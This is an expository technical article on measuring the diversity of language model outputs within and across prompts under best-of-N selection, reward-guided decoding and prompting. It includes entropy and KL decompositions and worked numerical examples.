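# Within-prompt and across-prompt diversity under best-of-N selection, reward-guided decoding and prompting

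## The two kinds of diversity and the methods that change them

A language model is a program that continues a text. The people who run one can change what it writes without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They can draw several responses and keep the best (best-of-N selection), let a second model influence the choice of words during generation (reward-guided decoding), or reword the request (prompting). These methods may also change how varied the responses are, but a reader who sees only one response will not notice.

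Suppose someone sends the request "Write a short story about a lighthouse keeper" sixteen times to a system steered in one of these ways. All sixteen stories are competent, but in every one the keeper finds a letter in a bottle from a lost brother. The person then sends sixteen different requests, for stories about a tax inspector, a runaway horse and so on, and gets sixteen different plots. Whether the output counts as diverse depends on which set one looks at.

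Real models come close to this even without steering. *Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) reports on 100 GPT-4 continuations of the opening of a very short Kafka story, in which the narrator asks a policeman the way to the station. In 50 of them the policeman sends him down the second street on the left, in 18 down the second on the right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. None resembles Kafka's own ending, in which the policeman says "Give it up!" and turns away. A reader who saw only one of these continuations could take it for an original piece of writing.

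### Base models, samples and rewards

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt (the text someone sends it), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. A sample is one response produced this way, and sending the same prompt again usually produces a different one.

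Temperature controls how randomly the system picks each token. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads them out. As the temperature approaches 0, the system always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding and gives the same response every time the prompt repeats. Two systems that run at different temperatures will therefore differ in diversity even without steering.

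The base model is the unmodified model that the steered system is compared with. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training on instructions or human preferences. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 responses per prompt from successive versions, or checkpoints, of the open model Olmo 3. On story prompts, the pretrained checkpoint produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct responses out of 16, and the checkpoints at the end of further training produced about 2.6. That drop comes from training, which changes the weights, and not from steering. But a steering method applied to one of the later checkpoints could preserve all of its base model's diversity and still produce the equivalent of only about 2.6 distinct responses,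 so anyone claiming that a method preserves diversity has to name the checkpoint.

A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to predict human preference. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person has marked the better one, so that the preferred response tends to get the higher number. The reward model used for the steering experiments in *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) gave the higher number to the human-preferred response in only about 75% of the pairs in a validation set.

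### Three ways to steer with the weights unchanged

In best-of-N, the system draws N candidates from the base model for one prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used. Returning sixteen responses with best-of-16 requires 256 candidates, and diversity here means diversity among the sixteen returned responses, not among the candidates.

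Reward-guided decoding applies the reward during generation. The version by Khanov and colleagues takes the k most likely next tokens and scores each by adding w times the reward of the text so far, including that token, to the base model's score for the token. It then either picks the highest-scoring token or samples among the k. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the rule, which multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the exponential of w times the reward and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. When w is zero, the rule leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

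Prompting needs no reward model. It involves rewording the request or adding to it, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), a persona or a few examples. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) observes that repeated samples from one prompt often cluster around similar solutions, and varies the role or instruction in the prompt to make the samples more diverse. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) report that prompting reliably raised the diversity they measured.

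### The two definitions

Both definitions use a diversity score D, which gives a set of texts a higher number the more the texts differ. A common choice is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the texts' embeddings, taken over every pair. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones.

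Take M prompts and collect K independent responses to each. Write y(i,j) for the j-th response to prompt i. Then:

```
within-prompt diversity
    = (1/M) × the sum, over i = 1 to M, of D( y(i,1), y(i,2), ..., y(i,K) )

across-prompt diversity
    = D( y(1,1), y(2,1), ..., y(M,1) )
```

The formulas come from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), who call the two kinds per-input and across-input diversity and used 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. To measure within-prompt diversity, we compute D separately for each prompt and average the results, so a story about the lighthouse keeper is never compared with one about the tax inspector. For across-prompt diversity, we compute D over a set containing one response per prompt, which rules out comparing two lighthouse stories.

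An invented example shows how far the numbers can part. Let D be the share of pairs whose plots differ. For every prompt the base model has four equally likely plots, and no two prompts share a plot. Steered system A settles on one plot for each prompt. Steered system B pays so little heed to the prompt that it draws from the same four plots whatever the request, again with equal chances. On average the scores are:

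| System | Within-prompt diversity | Across-prompt diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| A: one plot per prompt | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B: the same four plots for every prompt | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both columns are needed because the across-prompt column does not show the diversity lost under system A, and the within-prompt column does not show the loss under system B. Across-prompt diversity combines the spread of responses within each prompt with a between-prompt component, which comes from differences between the typical responses to different prompts. Exact identities for entropy and average distance can separate the two.

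### Variety inside one response

Some papers use "diversity" to mean how little a single response repeats its own words. This is within-response variety, which is neither of the two kinds above. Khanov and colleagues measure it by calculating the fraction of two-token runs in a response that are distinct, doing the same for runs of three and four tokens, and multiplying the three fractions. A response that never repeats a run of two tokens scores 1. If each word counts as one token, the line "the light went out the light went out" has 4 distinct pairs out of 7, 4 distinct triples out of 6 and 4 distinct runs of four out of 5, which gives a score of about 0.30.

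The steered system generally scored higher on this measure than ordinary decoding. However, both systems used greedy decoding, so each would return the same text every time a prompt was repeated, and the within-prompt diversity of both is zero. The result is good evidence that the steered responses were less repetitive to read, but it doesn't measure the spread of responses, although the abstract's phrase "semantic diversity" could easily lead a reader to think it does.

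### One response at a time, or the whole set

A steered system can resemble its base model in its individual responses or in how often it produces each kind of response. An individual response is base-like if a judge who sees it with its prompt decides that the base model could plausibly have written it. For the set of responses to look like the base model's, the steered system should also produce each plot about as often as the base model does over many repeats of a prompt.

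Best-of-N satisfies the single-response claim by construction, because the base model wrote every response the system returns. Selection can still greatly change how often each kind of response appears. If the reward model favours the letter-in-the-bottle plot whenever it is among the candidates, users nearly always get a plot that the base model writes only occasionally.

A watermarking technique gives an even cleaner separation. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) describes the Gumbel watermark, which marks text as machine-written by replacing the random numbers used in sampling with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Averaged over possible keys, each response is exactly as likely as it is under the unwatermarked model, and someone without the key cannot tell a single response from an ordinary sample. Yet while the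 key and seed stay fixed, the same prompt returns the same response each time, so within-prompt diversity is zero.

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) quantify the distinction in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They embed a set of reference texts and a set of generated texts and estimate the region each set occupies. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside the reference region, and recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside the generated region. If the reference texts are the base model's responses to one prompt, a system that always tells the bottle story would have high precision and very low recall. They also point out that standard human evaluation does not evaluate diversity, because people rate texts individually or in pairs.

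A developer who looks only at pairwise win rates can miss a loss of diversity. An automated judge preferred stories from Olmo 3's further-trained checkpoints to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. On the same prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity fell from the equivalent of 6.9 distinct responses to 2.6.

Published claims that a method preserves diversity sometimes rest on a single check. Verma and colleagues apply best-of-N to watermarked models and conclude that it preserves diversity across a dataset, which they regard as the diversity users actually experience. Their evidence is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, pooled over the outputs for a whole evaluation set. With N at 2 and the Gumbel watermark, the ratio rose from 0.1000 to 0.1034 for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 0.1201 to 0.1132 for Phi-3-mini. These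 small changes are consistent with preserved vocabulary diversity across prompts, but they would also be consistent with a system that had no within-prompt diversity and always gave the same response to a given prompt.

The paper acknowledges that selection reduces variety for a single prompt, but it defines that variety over the N candidates, which selection does not change. Selection can narrow the set of responses returned when the same prompt is repeated, and the type-token ratios do not measure that. It is also not obvious that users experience only the dataset as a whole. A thousand students who give the same system the same essay question encounter its within-prompt diversity, as does a writer who presses "regenerate" hoping for a new idea. An unqualified claim that steering preserves the base model's diversity requires measuring both within-prompt and across-prompt diversity.

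### From prediction to judgement

The work of measuring falls into four steps.

1. Predict what the method should do to the responses to one prompt, given its settings. Sometimes this settles the matter before anyone collects data, as with greedy decoding.
2. Sample from the steered system and from the named base model, with the same prompts and the same temperature, and collect K independent responses to each prompt. Under best-of-N, each of the K needs its own fresh batch of N candidates.
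3. Score the two diversities separately, and find out what the chosen D responds to. On the Olmo 3 stories, Karouzos and colleagues saw a word-level score rise from 0.23 to 0.80 while an embedding-based score fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a measurer who had only the word-level score would have reported a gain.
4. Judge the result against a fair comparison, and ask whether the responses that disappeared were worth having. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that language models repeat themselves, and set the similarity of responses to one prompt against that of responses to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues object that unrelated responses share no topic and so score near zero anyway. When they took pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the original paper's threshold for convergence. The original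 paper's same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect survives the harder comparison. For a steered system, the comparison that isolates the steering is with the base model's own responses to the same prompts.

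## Splitting total diversity into its two parts

In the invented example with four plots per prompt, system A lost all its within-prompt diversity, but the across-prompt score did not reflect the loss because the between-prompt component rose. A few lines of algebra separate the two parts exactly, first for entropy and then for average embedding distance.

### The entropy of pooled responses

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a response before seeing it. If a system gives response y with probability p(y), the entropy is the average of −log p(y) over the responses it produces. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. A system that always gives the same response has an entropy of 0 bits, one with two equally likely responses has 1 bit, and one with four has 2 bits. Raising 2 to the entropy in bits gives the effective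 number of responses.

Suppose someone repeatedly picks a prompt x at random from a test set, sends it to the system and throws the response onto a pile without noting which prompt it answered. In the long run, response y makes up a share p(y) of the pile, which is the average over prompts of p(y|x), the probability of y given prompt x. For every prompt and response:

```
−log p(y)  =  −log p(y|x)  +  log[ p(y|x) / p(y) ]
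```

The p(y|x) terms on the right cancel, so the line is true by construction. Averaging it over prompts and responses gives the identity:

```
H(Y)  =  H(Y|X)  +  I(X;Y)

entropy of the pool  =  average entropy given the prompt
                        + mutual information between prompt and response
```

H(Y|X) is within-prompt diversity measured as entropy. I(X;Y) is the between-prompt component, which measures how much a response reveals about its prompt. It is never negative, and it is zero when the system has the same distribution of responses for every prompt. It is at most the logarithm of the number of prompts. For 500 prompts that limit is almost 9 bits, so an increase in the between-prompt component can offset a large loss of within-prompt diversity in the total.

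The sum becomes a product when entropies are converted to effective numbers. A pool with 8 effective responses could come from 4 per prompt and a between-prompt factor of 2, or from 1 per prompt and a factor of 8. The per-prompt figure is a geometric mean, because the identity averages entropies. If one prompt has 1 effective response and another has 16, their entropies are 0 and 4 bits, the average is 2 bits, and the per-prompt figure is 4. The identity fails with the ordinary average of 1 and 16, which is 8.5.

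Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so in practice we have to sort responses into categories, such as plots or final answers, before computing entropies. The identity holds however we sort them, but the entropies depend on the categories we choose.

### Three cases with two prompts

The following cases use two prompts, sent equally often, and responses labelled A to D.

(a) For each of two prompts, the base model is equally likely to answer A or B. The method always answers A to the first prompt and B to the second.

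(b) The two systems swap behaviors. The base model always answers A to one prompt and B to the other, and the method picks A or B with equal probability on each.

(c) The base model answers A or B to one prompt and C or D to the other, with equal probability. The method answers A or B to both.

| Case | System | Within-prompt entropy | Mutual information | Entropy of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
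| (a) | Base model | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (a) | Method | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (b) | Base model | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| (b) | Method | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (c) | Base model | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| (c) | Method | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In case (a), the pool is half A and half B for both systems, so no score computed on the pool can distinguish the two systems, however many responses it contains. If a user sends the same prompt twice, the base model gives two different answers half the time, while the method never does.

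Case (b) shows that a rise in within-prompt diversity can be a fault. One prompt asks for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy. The base model answers Paris to the first and Rome to the second, while the method answers each with one of the two cities at random. The pool is again unchanged, but within-prompt entropy rises by one bit because the method's answers don't depend on which country the prompt names.

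In case (c), the within-prompt score stays the same because the method still gives two equally likely answers to each prompt. But the method has stopped using C and D, so the pool has shrunk from four effective responses to two. The same thing would happen if a steered system started writing lighthouse stories for people who asked for stories about a tax inspector.

### The same split for embedding distances

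Most studies of open-ended text compare embeddings instead of counting categories. Let every embedding have length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two responses is their dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) and their cosine distance is 1 minus that. Write m(i) for the average embedding of all the responses a system might give to prompt i. For two independent responses, the expected dot product is the dot product of their averages. If both answer prompt i, this is m(i)·m(i), the squared length of m(i). If they answer different prompts i and j, it is m(i)·m(j). Therefore:

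```
within-prompt distance    W = 1 − average over i of |m(i)|²

across-prompt distance    A = 1 − average over i ≠ j of m(i)·m(j)

between-prompt component  A − W = average over i ≠ j of ½ |m(i) − m(j)|²
```

The last line comes from expanding the square, and it means the between-prompt component is half the average squared distance between the typical responses to different prompts. Since a square cannot be negative, the across-prompt distance is never smaller than the within-prompt distance, apart from sampling error.

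Here is an invented comparison in which the across-prompt score doesn't move at all:

| System | Within-prompt distance | Between-prompt component | Across-prompt distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Method | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The method's within-prompt distance is 0.12 lower than the base model's, a drop of more than a third, and its between-prompt component is higher by the same amount. These numbers are on a realistic scale. Karouzos and colleagues measured an average within-prompt distance across 15 tasks of 0.32 for the pretrained Olmo 3 checkpoint, and 0.12 and 0.11 for the final checkpoints of two lines of further training.

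Part of the growth in the between-prompt component is automatic. When the responses to a prompt cluster more tightly, their average embedding gets longer, because |m(i)|² is 1 minus the within-prompt distance for that prompt. If the method had only lengthened every average embedding in the same proportion, without changing its direction, the within-prompt distance would still fall from 0.32 to 0.20. The across-prompt distance would fall from 0.78 to about 0.74, so the between-prompt component would rise from 0.46 to 0.54. Only the remaining 0.04 of the rise in the table requires the directions of the average embeddings to differ more than before.

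Kirk and colleagues compared a summarisation model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against the supervised model it started from. On sentence embeddings, the RLHF model had much lower within-prompt diversity and only slightly lower across-prompt diversity. They took the small across-prompt drop as evidence of "mode collapse", a tendency to write in one particular style whatever the prompt. But if within-prompt distance fell by more than across-prompt distance, the between-prompt component must have risen. The same pattern would appear if the summaries for each prompt became more alike while the typical summary for each prompt stayed the same, so the small drop is weak evidence for a shared style.

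They also measured the diversity of best-of-16, but only across prompts, where it was similar to or higher than the supervised model's on two of three metrics. Both rows of the invented table would fit this result, so we can't infer the within-prompt diversity of best-of-16 from it.

To estimate the between-prompt component, we should compute the two average distances from pairs of separate responses and subtract. Averaging each prompt's K embeddings first and then measuring distances between the averages overestimates the component, because each average contains sampling noise. The excess is W/K, which is 0.02 for the table's base model at 16 responses per prompt.

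### How pooling weights the two parts

Some studies average the distance between all pairs of responses in a pool that has several responses per prompt. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the formula for such an average, using solutions to mathematics problems grouped by approach. The average equals the share of pairs from the same group times their average distance, plus the share of pairs from different groups times their average distance.

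With 500 prompts and 16 responses to each, every response can be paired with 15 others that answer the same prompt and 7,984 that answer a different one. Same-prompt pairs therefore make up about 0.19% of the total. The method in the invented table would lower the average over all pairs by roughly 0.0002, which is too little to notice.

The formula also works within a single prompt. The researchers applied it to DIVER, a method that had recovered some diversity in wording and in the equations used. The gain in wording came mainly from solutions with the same approach, and the range of approaches had not widened as much. To check the equations, they compared sets of four solutions that shared one approach with sets of two solutions from each of two approaches. Equation diversity rose mainly in the same-approach sets. A within-prompt score can therefore hide a loss of ideas, much as a pooled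 score hides a loss within prompts.

### Splitting the variance of a score

The law of total variance is a similar split for numbers. The variance of a score equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies this split to whether a model answers correctly, and separates the difficulty of the item, the effect of rewording the prompt and the variation from run to run. An experiment with only one run per wording can't separate the last two, so run-to-run variation counts as an effect of the wording. *Brittlebench* reports only two components, and treats the prompt component as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

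The shares depend heavily on what the researchers score. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, the choice of model for 41%, and repeated sampling from the same model for about 11%. For fluency, meaning the quantity of output, the prompt accounted for 4%, the model for 51% and repeated sampling for 34%. These figures describe how much the ratings vary, not how much the responses themselves vary, since ten responses with the same originality rating could contain ten different ideas or all repeat the same one.

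### Why matching pools prove little

Another option is to compare the two distributions directly with the KL divergence, instead of comparing their entropies. If q is the method's probabilities and p is the base model's, the KL divergence of q from p is the average of log(q/p) over responses drawn from the method. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A small KL divergence between the pools does not prove that the method has left the base model's behaviour unchanged.

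Both systems get the same prompts equally often, so Bayes' rule gives, for every prompt and response:

```
log[ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ]  =  log[ q(y) / p(y) ]  +  log[ q(x|y) / p(x|y) ]
```

Here q(x|y) is the probability that a response y from the method's pool answered prompt x, and p(x|y) is the same for the base model. Averaging over the method's prompts and responses gives:

```
average per-prompt KL  =  KL between the pools
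                          + average KL between the guesses about the prompt
```

The last term can't be negative, so the KL divergence between the pools is at most the average per-prompt KL divergence. The same bound follows from the joint convexity of KL divergence, a property listed in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012). Joint convexity means that averaging several pairs of distributions never gives a divergence above the average of the separate ones. Pooling discards the record of which prompt each response answered, so the bound also follows from the data processing inequality, which *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) explains as the idea that discarding information makes two things less dissimilar.

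In case (a), the KL divergence between the pools is 0 and the average per-prompt KL divergence is 1 bit. The 1-bit difference comes entirely from what can be inferred about the prompt from a response. If the base model responds with A, the prompt could be either one, but if the method responds with A, only one prompt is possible. In case (b), the gap is infinite because the method sometimes gives answers that the base model never gives to that prompt. A real language model gives almost every text a tiny probability, so the per-prompt divergence would be finite but could still be very large.

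Because of this inequality, an upper bound on the KL divergence for each prompt, such as the known bound for best-of-N, also applies to the pool. However, a small divergence between pools does not limit the divergence for any single prompt. Many evaluations still collect only pools. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, takes one output per input to study general linguistic patterns over a broad range of texts. This design suits that purpose, but it could not detect the change in case (a).

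### What repeated responses reveal

In *Beyond One Output* (2026), an interview study of people who write prompts for language models, one participant complained that "a single output from model A could have also come from model B". Another recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviours.

KL divergence explains why the repetition helps. If K responses to one prompt are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

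```
KL for K independent responses to a prompt  =  K × KL for one response
```

Suppose the base model uses the letter-in-the-bottle plot in a quarter of its lighthouse stories, and a steered system returns only those stories, otherwise unchanged. Van Erven and Harremoës show that a distribution restricted to a set of outcomes diverges from the original by −ln of the set's original probability, here ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A judge learns very little from one bottle story, since the base model writes one every fourth time. Over sixteen responses to the same prompt, the divergence grows to about 22 nats, and the chance that the base model would write sixteen bottle stories in a row is 1 in 4.3 billion.

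For subtler steering, Pinsker's inequality limits how often any judge can correctly guess which of the two systems, chosen by a coin toss, produced the responses it sees. If the KL divergence is 0.02 nats per response, the judge can be right at most 55% of the time after one response. With sixteen responses, the divergence is 0.32 nats and the limit rises to 70%. A real judge may do worse, but one that can't tell the systems apart from a single response may still be able to do so from a larger set.

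The addition rule holds only when responses are independent. Responses with the Gumbel watermark described earlier are not, because the same prompt always returns the same text while the key stays fixed. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely responses. For a judge who doesn't know the key, one watermarked response has a KL divergence of exactly zero from the base model, so the addition rule would give zero for sixteen responses. The actual divergence is 15 × ln 4, or about 21 nats, because the other fifteen always match the first.

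### The Conditional Vendi score

The entropy identity requires categories, and the distance identity reduces diversity to an average over pairs. *Conditional Vendi Score* (Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the entropy identity that uses degrees of similarity instead of categories.

It extends the Vendi score, an effective number of dissimilar texts. To compute the score for n texts, we make an n-by-n table of their similarities, with 1 for identical texts and 0 for unrelated ones, divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues. These are n non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and reflect how the texts group together. The score is the exponential of their entropy. For example, ten copies each of three unrelated stories give three eigenvalues of one third and 27 zeros, so the score is 3.

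For the conditional score we also need a table of similarities between the prompts. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a joint table, in which two entries count as similar only if both their prompts and their responses are similar. Writing H for the entropy of a table's eigenvalues:

```
Conditional-Vendi  =  exp[ H(joint table) − H(prompt table) ]

Vendi  =  Conditional-Vendi × Information-Vendi
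```

Conditional-Vendi is meant to measure the diversity that comes from the model, and Information-Vendi the diversity that comes from the prompts. If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the scores agree with the toy cases. In case (a), the ordinary Vendi score is 2 for both the base model and the method, but Conditional-Vendi falls from 2 for the base model to 1 for the method, and Information-Vendi rises from 1 to 2.

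In an experiment that illustrates the split, Jalali and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of up to ten kinds of animal, once from prompts that named the animal and once from prompts that said only "an animal". The ordinary Vendi score grew with the number of kinds in both conditions. Conditional-Vendi grew clearly when the variety came from the model and only slightly when it came from the prompts.

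The score can be computed on existing data with only one response per prompt, because it treats similar prompts as near-repeats. But the result then depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as near-repeats, which the user sets through a bandwidth. If the bandwidth is so narrow that every prompt counts as unique, and each has one response, the score is 1 whatever the responses contain. If it is so wide that all prompts count as the same, the score equals the ordinary pooled Vendi score. (An appendix to the paper associates a very large bandwidth with an average of per-prompt scores, but under the formula a very narrow bandwidth gives that kind of result, provided each prompt has several responses.) For bandwidths between these extremes, the researchers prove that if the prompts fall into well-separated groups, a truncated version of the score is close to a weighted geometric mean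 of the groups' Vendi scores.

Conditional-Vendi can count differences between similar prompts as within-prompt diversity. Suppose a system receives twenty slightly different requests for a lighthouse story and has one fixed plot for each, with all twenty plots different. Its within-prompt diversity is zero, but its Conditional-Vendi score would be high if the bandwidth puts the twenty requests in one group.

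In the test on language models, the researchers generated 20,000 short stories with Llama 2 at each of four temperatures, covering ten genres with twenty subjects and themes in each. Conditional-Vendi rose with temperature, as it should, from 45.4 at 0.4 to 49.6 at 1.3. The 9% rise is small for such a large change in temperature, perhaps because differences between subjects within a genre make up much of the score.

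The score also needs a lot of data. In tests on image generation, the original version had not stabilized at 25,000 samples. The truncated version, which keeps only the 10,000 largest eigenvalues, stabilized before 15,000. So did Conditional-RKE, a variant that needs no eigenvalues. Both still depend on the embeddings, so scores are comparable only when the embedding model and bandwidth are the same.

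Conditional-Vendi is simpler to compute when each prompt can be sent repeatedly. With K responses to each of a set of unrelated prompts, it equals the geometric mean of the per-prompt Vendi scores, each of which needs only a K-by-K table. Karouzos and colleagues scored prompts separately, with 16 responses each, and found an average of about 3.4 effective responses for the pretrained Olmo 3 checkpoint and 1.8 at the end of further training.

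## Predicting what best-of-N does to the responses to one prompt

Someone who knows how a base model answers a prompt and how the reward model ranks those answers can predict what best-of-N will return without running it. The loss of within-prompt diversity depends on N and on how similar the top-ranked responses are.

### From reward ranks to probabilities

Suppose that no two responses to a given prompt have the same reward. For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model has a reward no higher than y's, and G(y) the probability that its reward is strictly lower. Then F(y) − G(y) = p(y), the base model's probability of writing y.

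The best of N candidates has a reward no higher than y's only if the same is true of all N. The draws are independent, so the chance of this is F(y) multiplied by itself N times. By the same argument, the best candidate ranks strictly below y with probability G(y)^N. Subtracting leaves the chance that the best candidate is y itself:

```
best-of-N probability of y  =  F(y)^N − G(y)^N
```

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula for any model with a finite number of possible responses. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the rewards, so doubling every reward or widening the gaps between them doesn't change which response it returns.

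Any single long response has a tiny probability, and the formula then takes a simpler form. Let u be the share of the base model's responses that rank below y, so that u = 0.9 means y beats 90% of them. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the result as a reweighting of the base model:

```
best-of-N probability of y  ≈  N × u^(N−1) × p(y)
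```

At N = 16, the best response becomes 16 times as likely as before, while the median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Responses above u = 0.83, the top 17%, become more common, and the rest become rarer. Half of the responses best-of-16 returns come from the top 4.2% of the base model's responses. A quick way to predict a loss of diversity is therefore to read the few highest-scoring responses in a large base sample and see whether they are alike.

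### Why single responses stay base-like

Best-of-N can return y only if y is among the N candidates, and the chance of that is at most N times p(y). No response can therefore become more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. The same limit applies to any category of responses, however badly the reward model ranks the candidates. If the base model produces garbled text once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in 10,000, even if a flaw in the reward model ranks garbled text highest.

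This limit does little to protect diversity. Suppose the base model uses the letter-in-the-bottle plot in one of every 16 lighthouse stories, and the reward model ranks those stories above all others. Best-of-16, which only selects among stories the base model wrote, then returns one with this plot 64% of the time. The plot has become about ten times as common, which is well within the limit.

Best-of-N responses can resemble the base model's and still be detectable. At N = 16, a judge who could see the reward scores would be right 89% of the time when guessing whether a single response came from the base model or from best-of-16. The best strategy is to guess best-of-16 whenever the response's reward ranks in the top 17%. A judge without the scores has much less information.

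### The KL bound and the win rate

The reweighting formula also gives the KL divergence from the base model. The logarithm of the weight is log N + (N−1) log u, and the average of log u over the responses that best-of-N returns is −1/N. Therefore:

```
KL divergence  =  log N − (N−1)/N
```

The formula gives 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 4.55 nats at N = 256. Beirami and colleagues show that it is only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. The bound holds for each prompt, and so also for the average over prompts.

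The true divergence is lower than the formula gives when the same response is likely to appear more than once among the N candidates, because a repeat adds no new option. The paper's example is a model with two equally likely responses, one of which has the higher reward. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better response almost every time, and the divergence rises towards log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. More generally, the divergence can't exceed the negative log of the base model's probability for the top-ranked response.

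The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1) times the probability that two independent base responses are identical. At N = 16, the multiplier is 480. Two long stories sampled at temperature 1 almost never match word for word, so the formula is nearly exact for them. It can be far too high for one-word answers or at temperatures close to 0. Under greedy decoding, all the candidates are the same and the true divergence is zero.

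The win rate is the probability that the reward model scores a best-of-N response above a fresh response from the base model. The N candidates and the fresh response are N+1 independent draws, each equally likely to score highest, so without ties the win rate is N/(N+1). That is 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16. If a tie counts as half a win, ties can only lower the win rate. Human readers may prefer the best-of-N response less often than the reward model does.

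Gui and colleagues show that no other way of steering with the same KL divergence could beat this win rate by 1 percentage point or more. Best-of-N therefore raises reward very efficiently for its divergence, but this doesn't determine how much diversity is lost, because for long responses the divergence and the win rate depend only on N. They are the same for a prompt where every plot survives as for one where only a single plot does.

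The reason is easier to see in a simpler system. A system that returned only the top 16% of the base model's responses would also have a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, whether those responses contained every plot in its usual proportion or only one plot.

### A worked example with three kinds of answer

Suppose someone asks for a gift idea. The base model suggests an outing with probability 0.2, a book with probability 0.5 and a voucher with probability 0.3. The reward model scores every outing above every book, and every book above every voucher.

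Best-of-N returns a voucher only when all N candidates are vouchers, which has probability 0.3^N. It returns an outing unless all N candidates are something else, so the probability of an outing is 1 − 0.8^N. Otherwise it returns a book, which has probability 0.8^N − 0.3^N.

| N | Outing | Book | Voucher | Effective number of kinds | KL over kinds (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
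| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 2.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.550 | 0.090 | 2.49 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.402 | 0.008 | 2.05 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 1.14 | 1.46 | 1.84 |

If sixteen people send this request to the base model, it will suggest an outing to about three of them on average, a book to eight and a voucher to five. Best-of-16 will usually suggest an outing to fifteen or all sixteen. None of them would find the suggestion odd, since the base model makes it one time in five.

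The KL divergence in the table compares only the kinds of answer, so it stays below the bound for full texts. It cannot exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, because the base model suggests an outing with probability 0.2. Books become slightly more common at N = 2 because they replace vouchers more often than outings replace books.

Best-of-N can also raise within-prompt diversity before lowering it as N grows. Suppose there are only two kinds of answer, and the higher-ranked kind has a base probability of 0.05. The base model then has 1.22 effective kinds. At N = 16, the higher-ranked kind makes up 56% of responses and the effective number is 1.99, close to the maximum of 2. At N = 64, it makes up 96% and the effective number falls to 1.17. A test that finds no loss of diversity at N = 16 therefore doesn't show that there is none at N = 64.

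### When reward does not follow the kind of answer

In the gift example, the reward depends only on the kind of gift. Suppose instead that it depends only on spelling and grammar, and that responses suggesting outings, books and vouchers are equally well written. Picking the best-written candidate then leaves the probabilities of the three kinds at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for every N, and the effective number of kinds at 2.80. The win rate at N = 16 is still 94%, and the KL divergence over full texts is still about 1.84 nats.

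Real reward models will usually fall in between. If two plots are equally common and their rewards are normally distributed with the same spread and averages one standard deviation apart, a story with the favoured plot beats a story with the other 76% of the time. Best-of-16 returns the favoured plot 86% of the time, which reduces the effective number of plots from 2 to 1.49. Best-of-N selects from the upper tail of the rewards, where the favoured plot is more common than it is overall.

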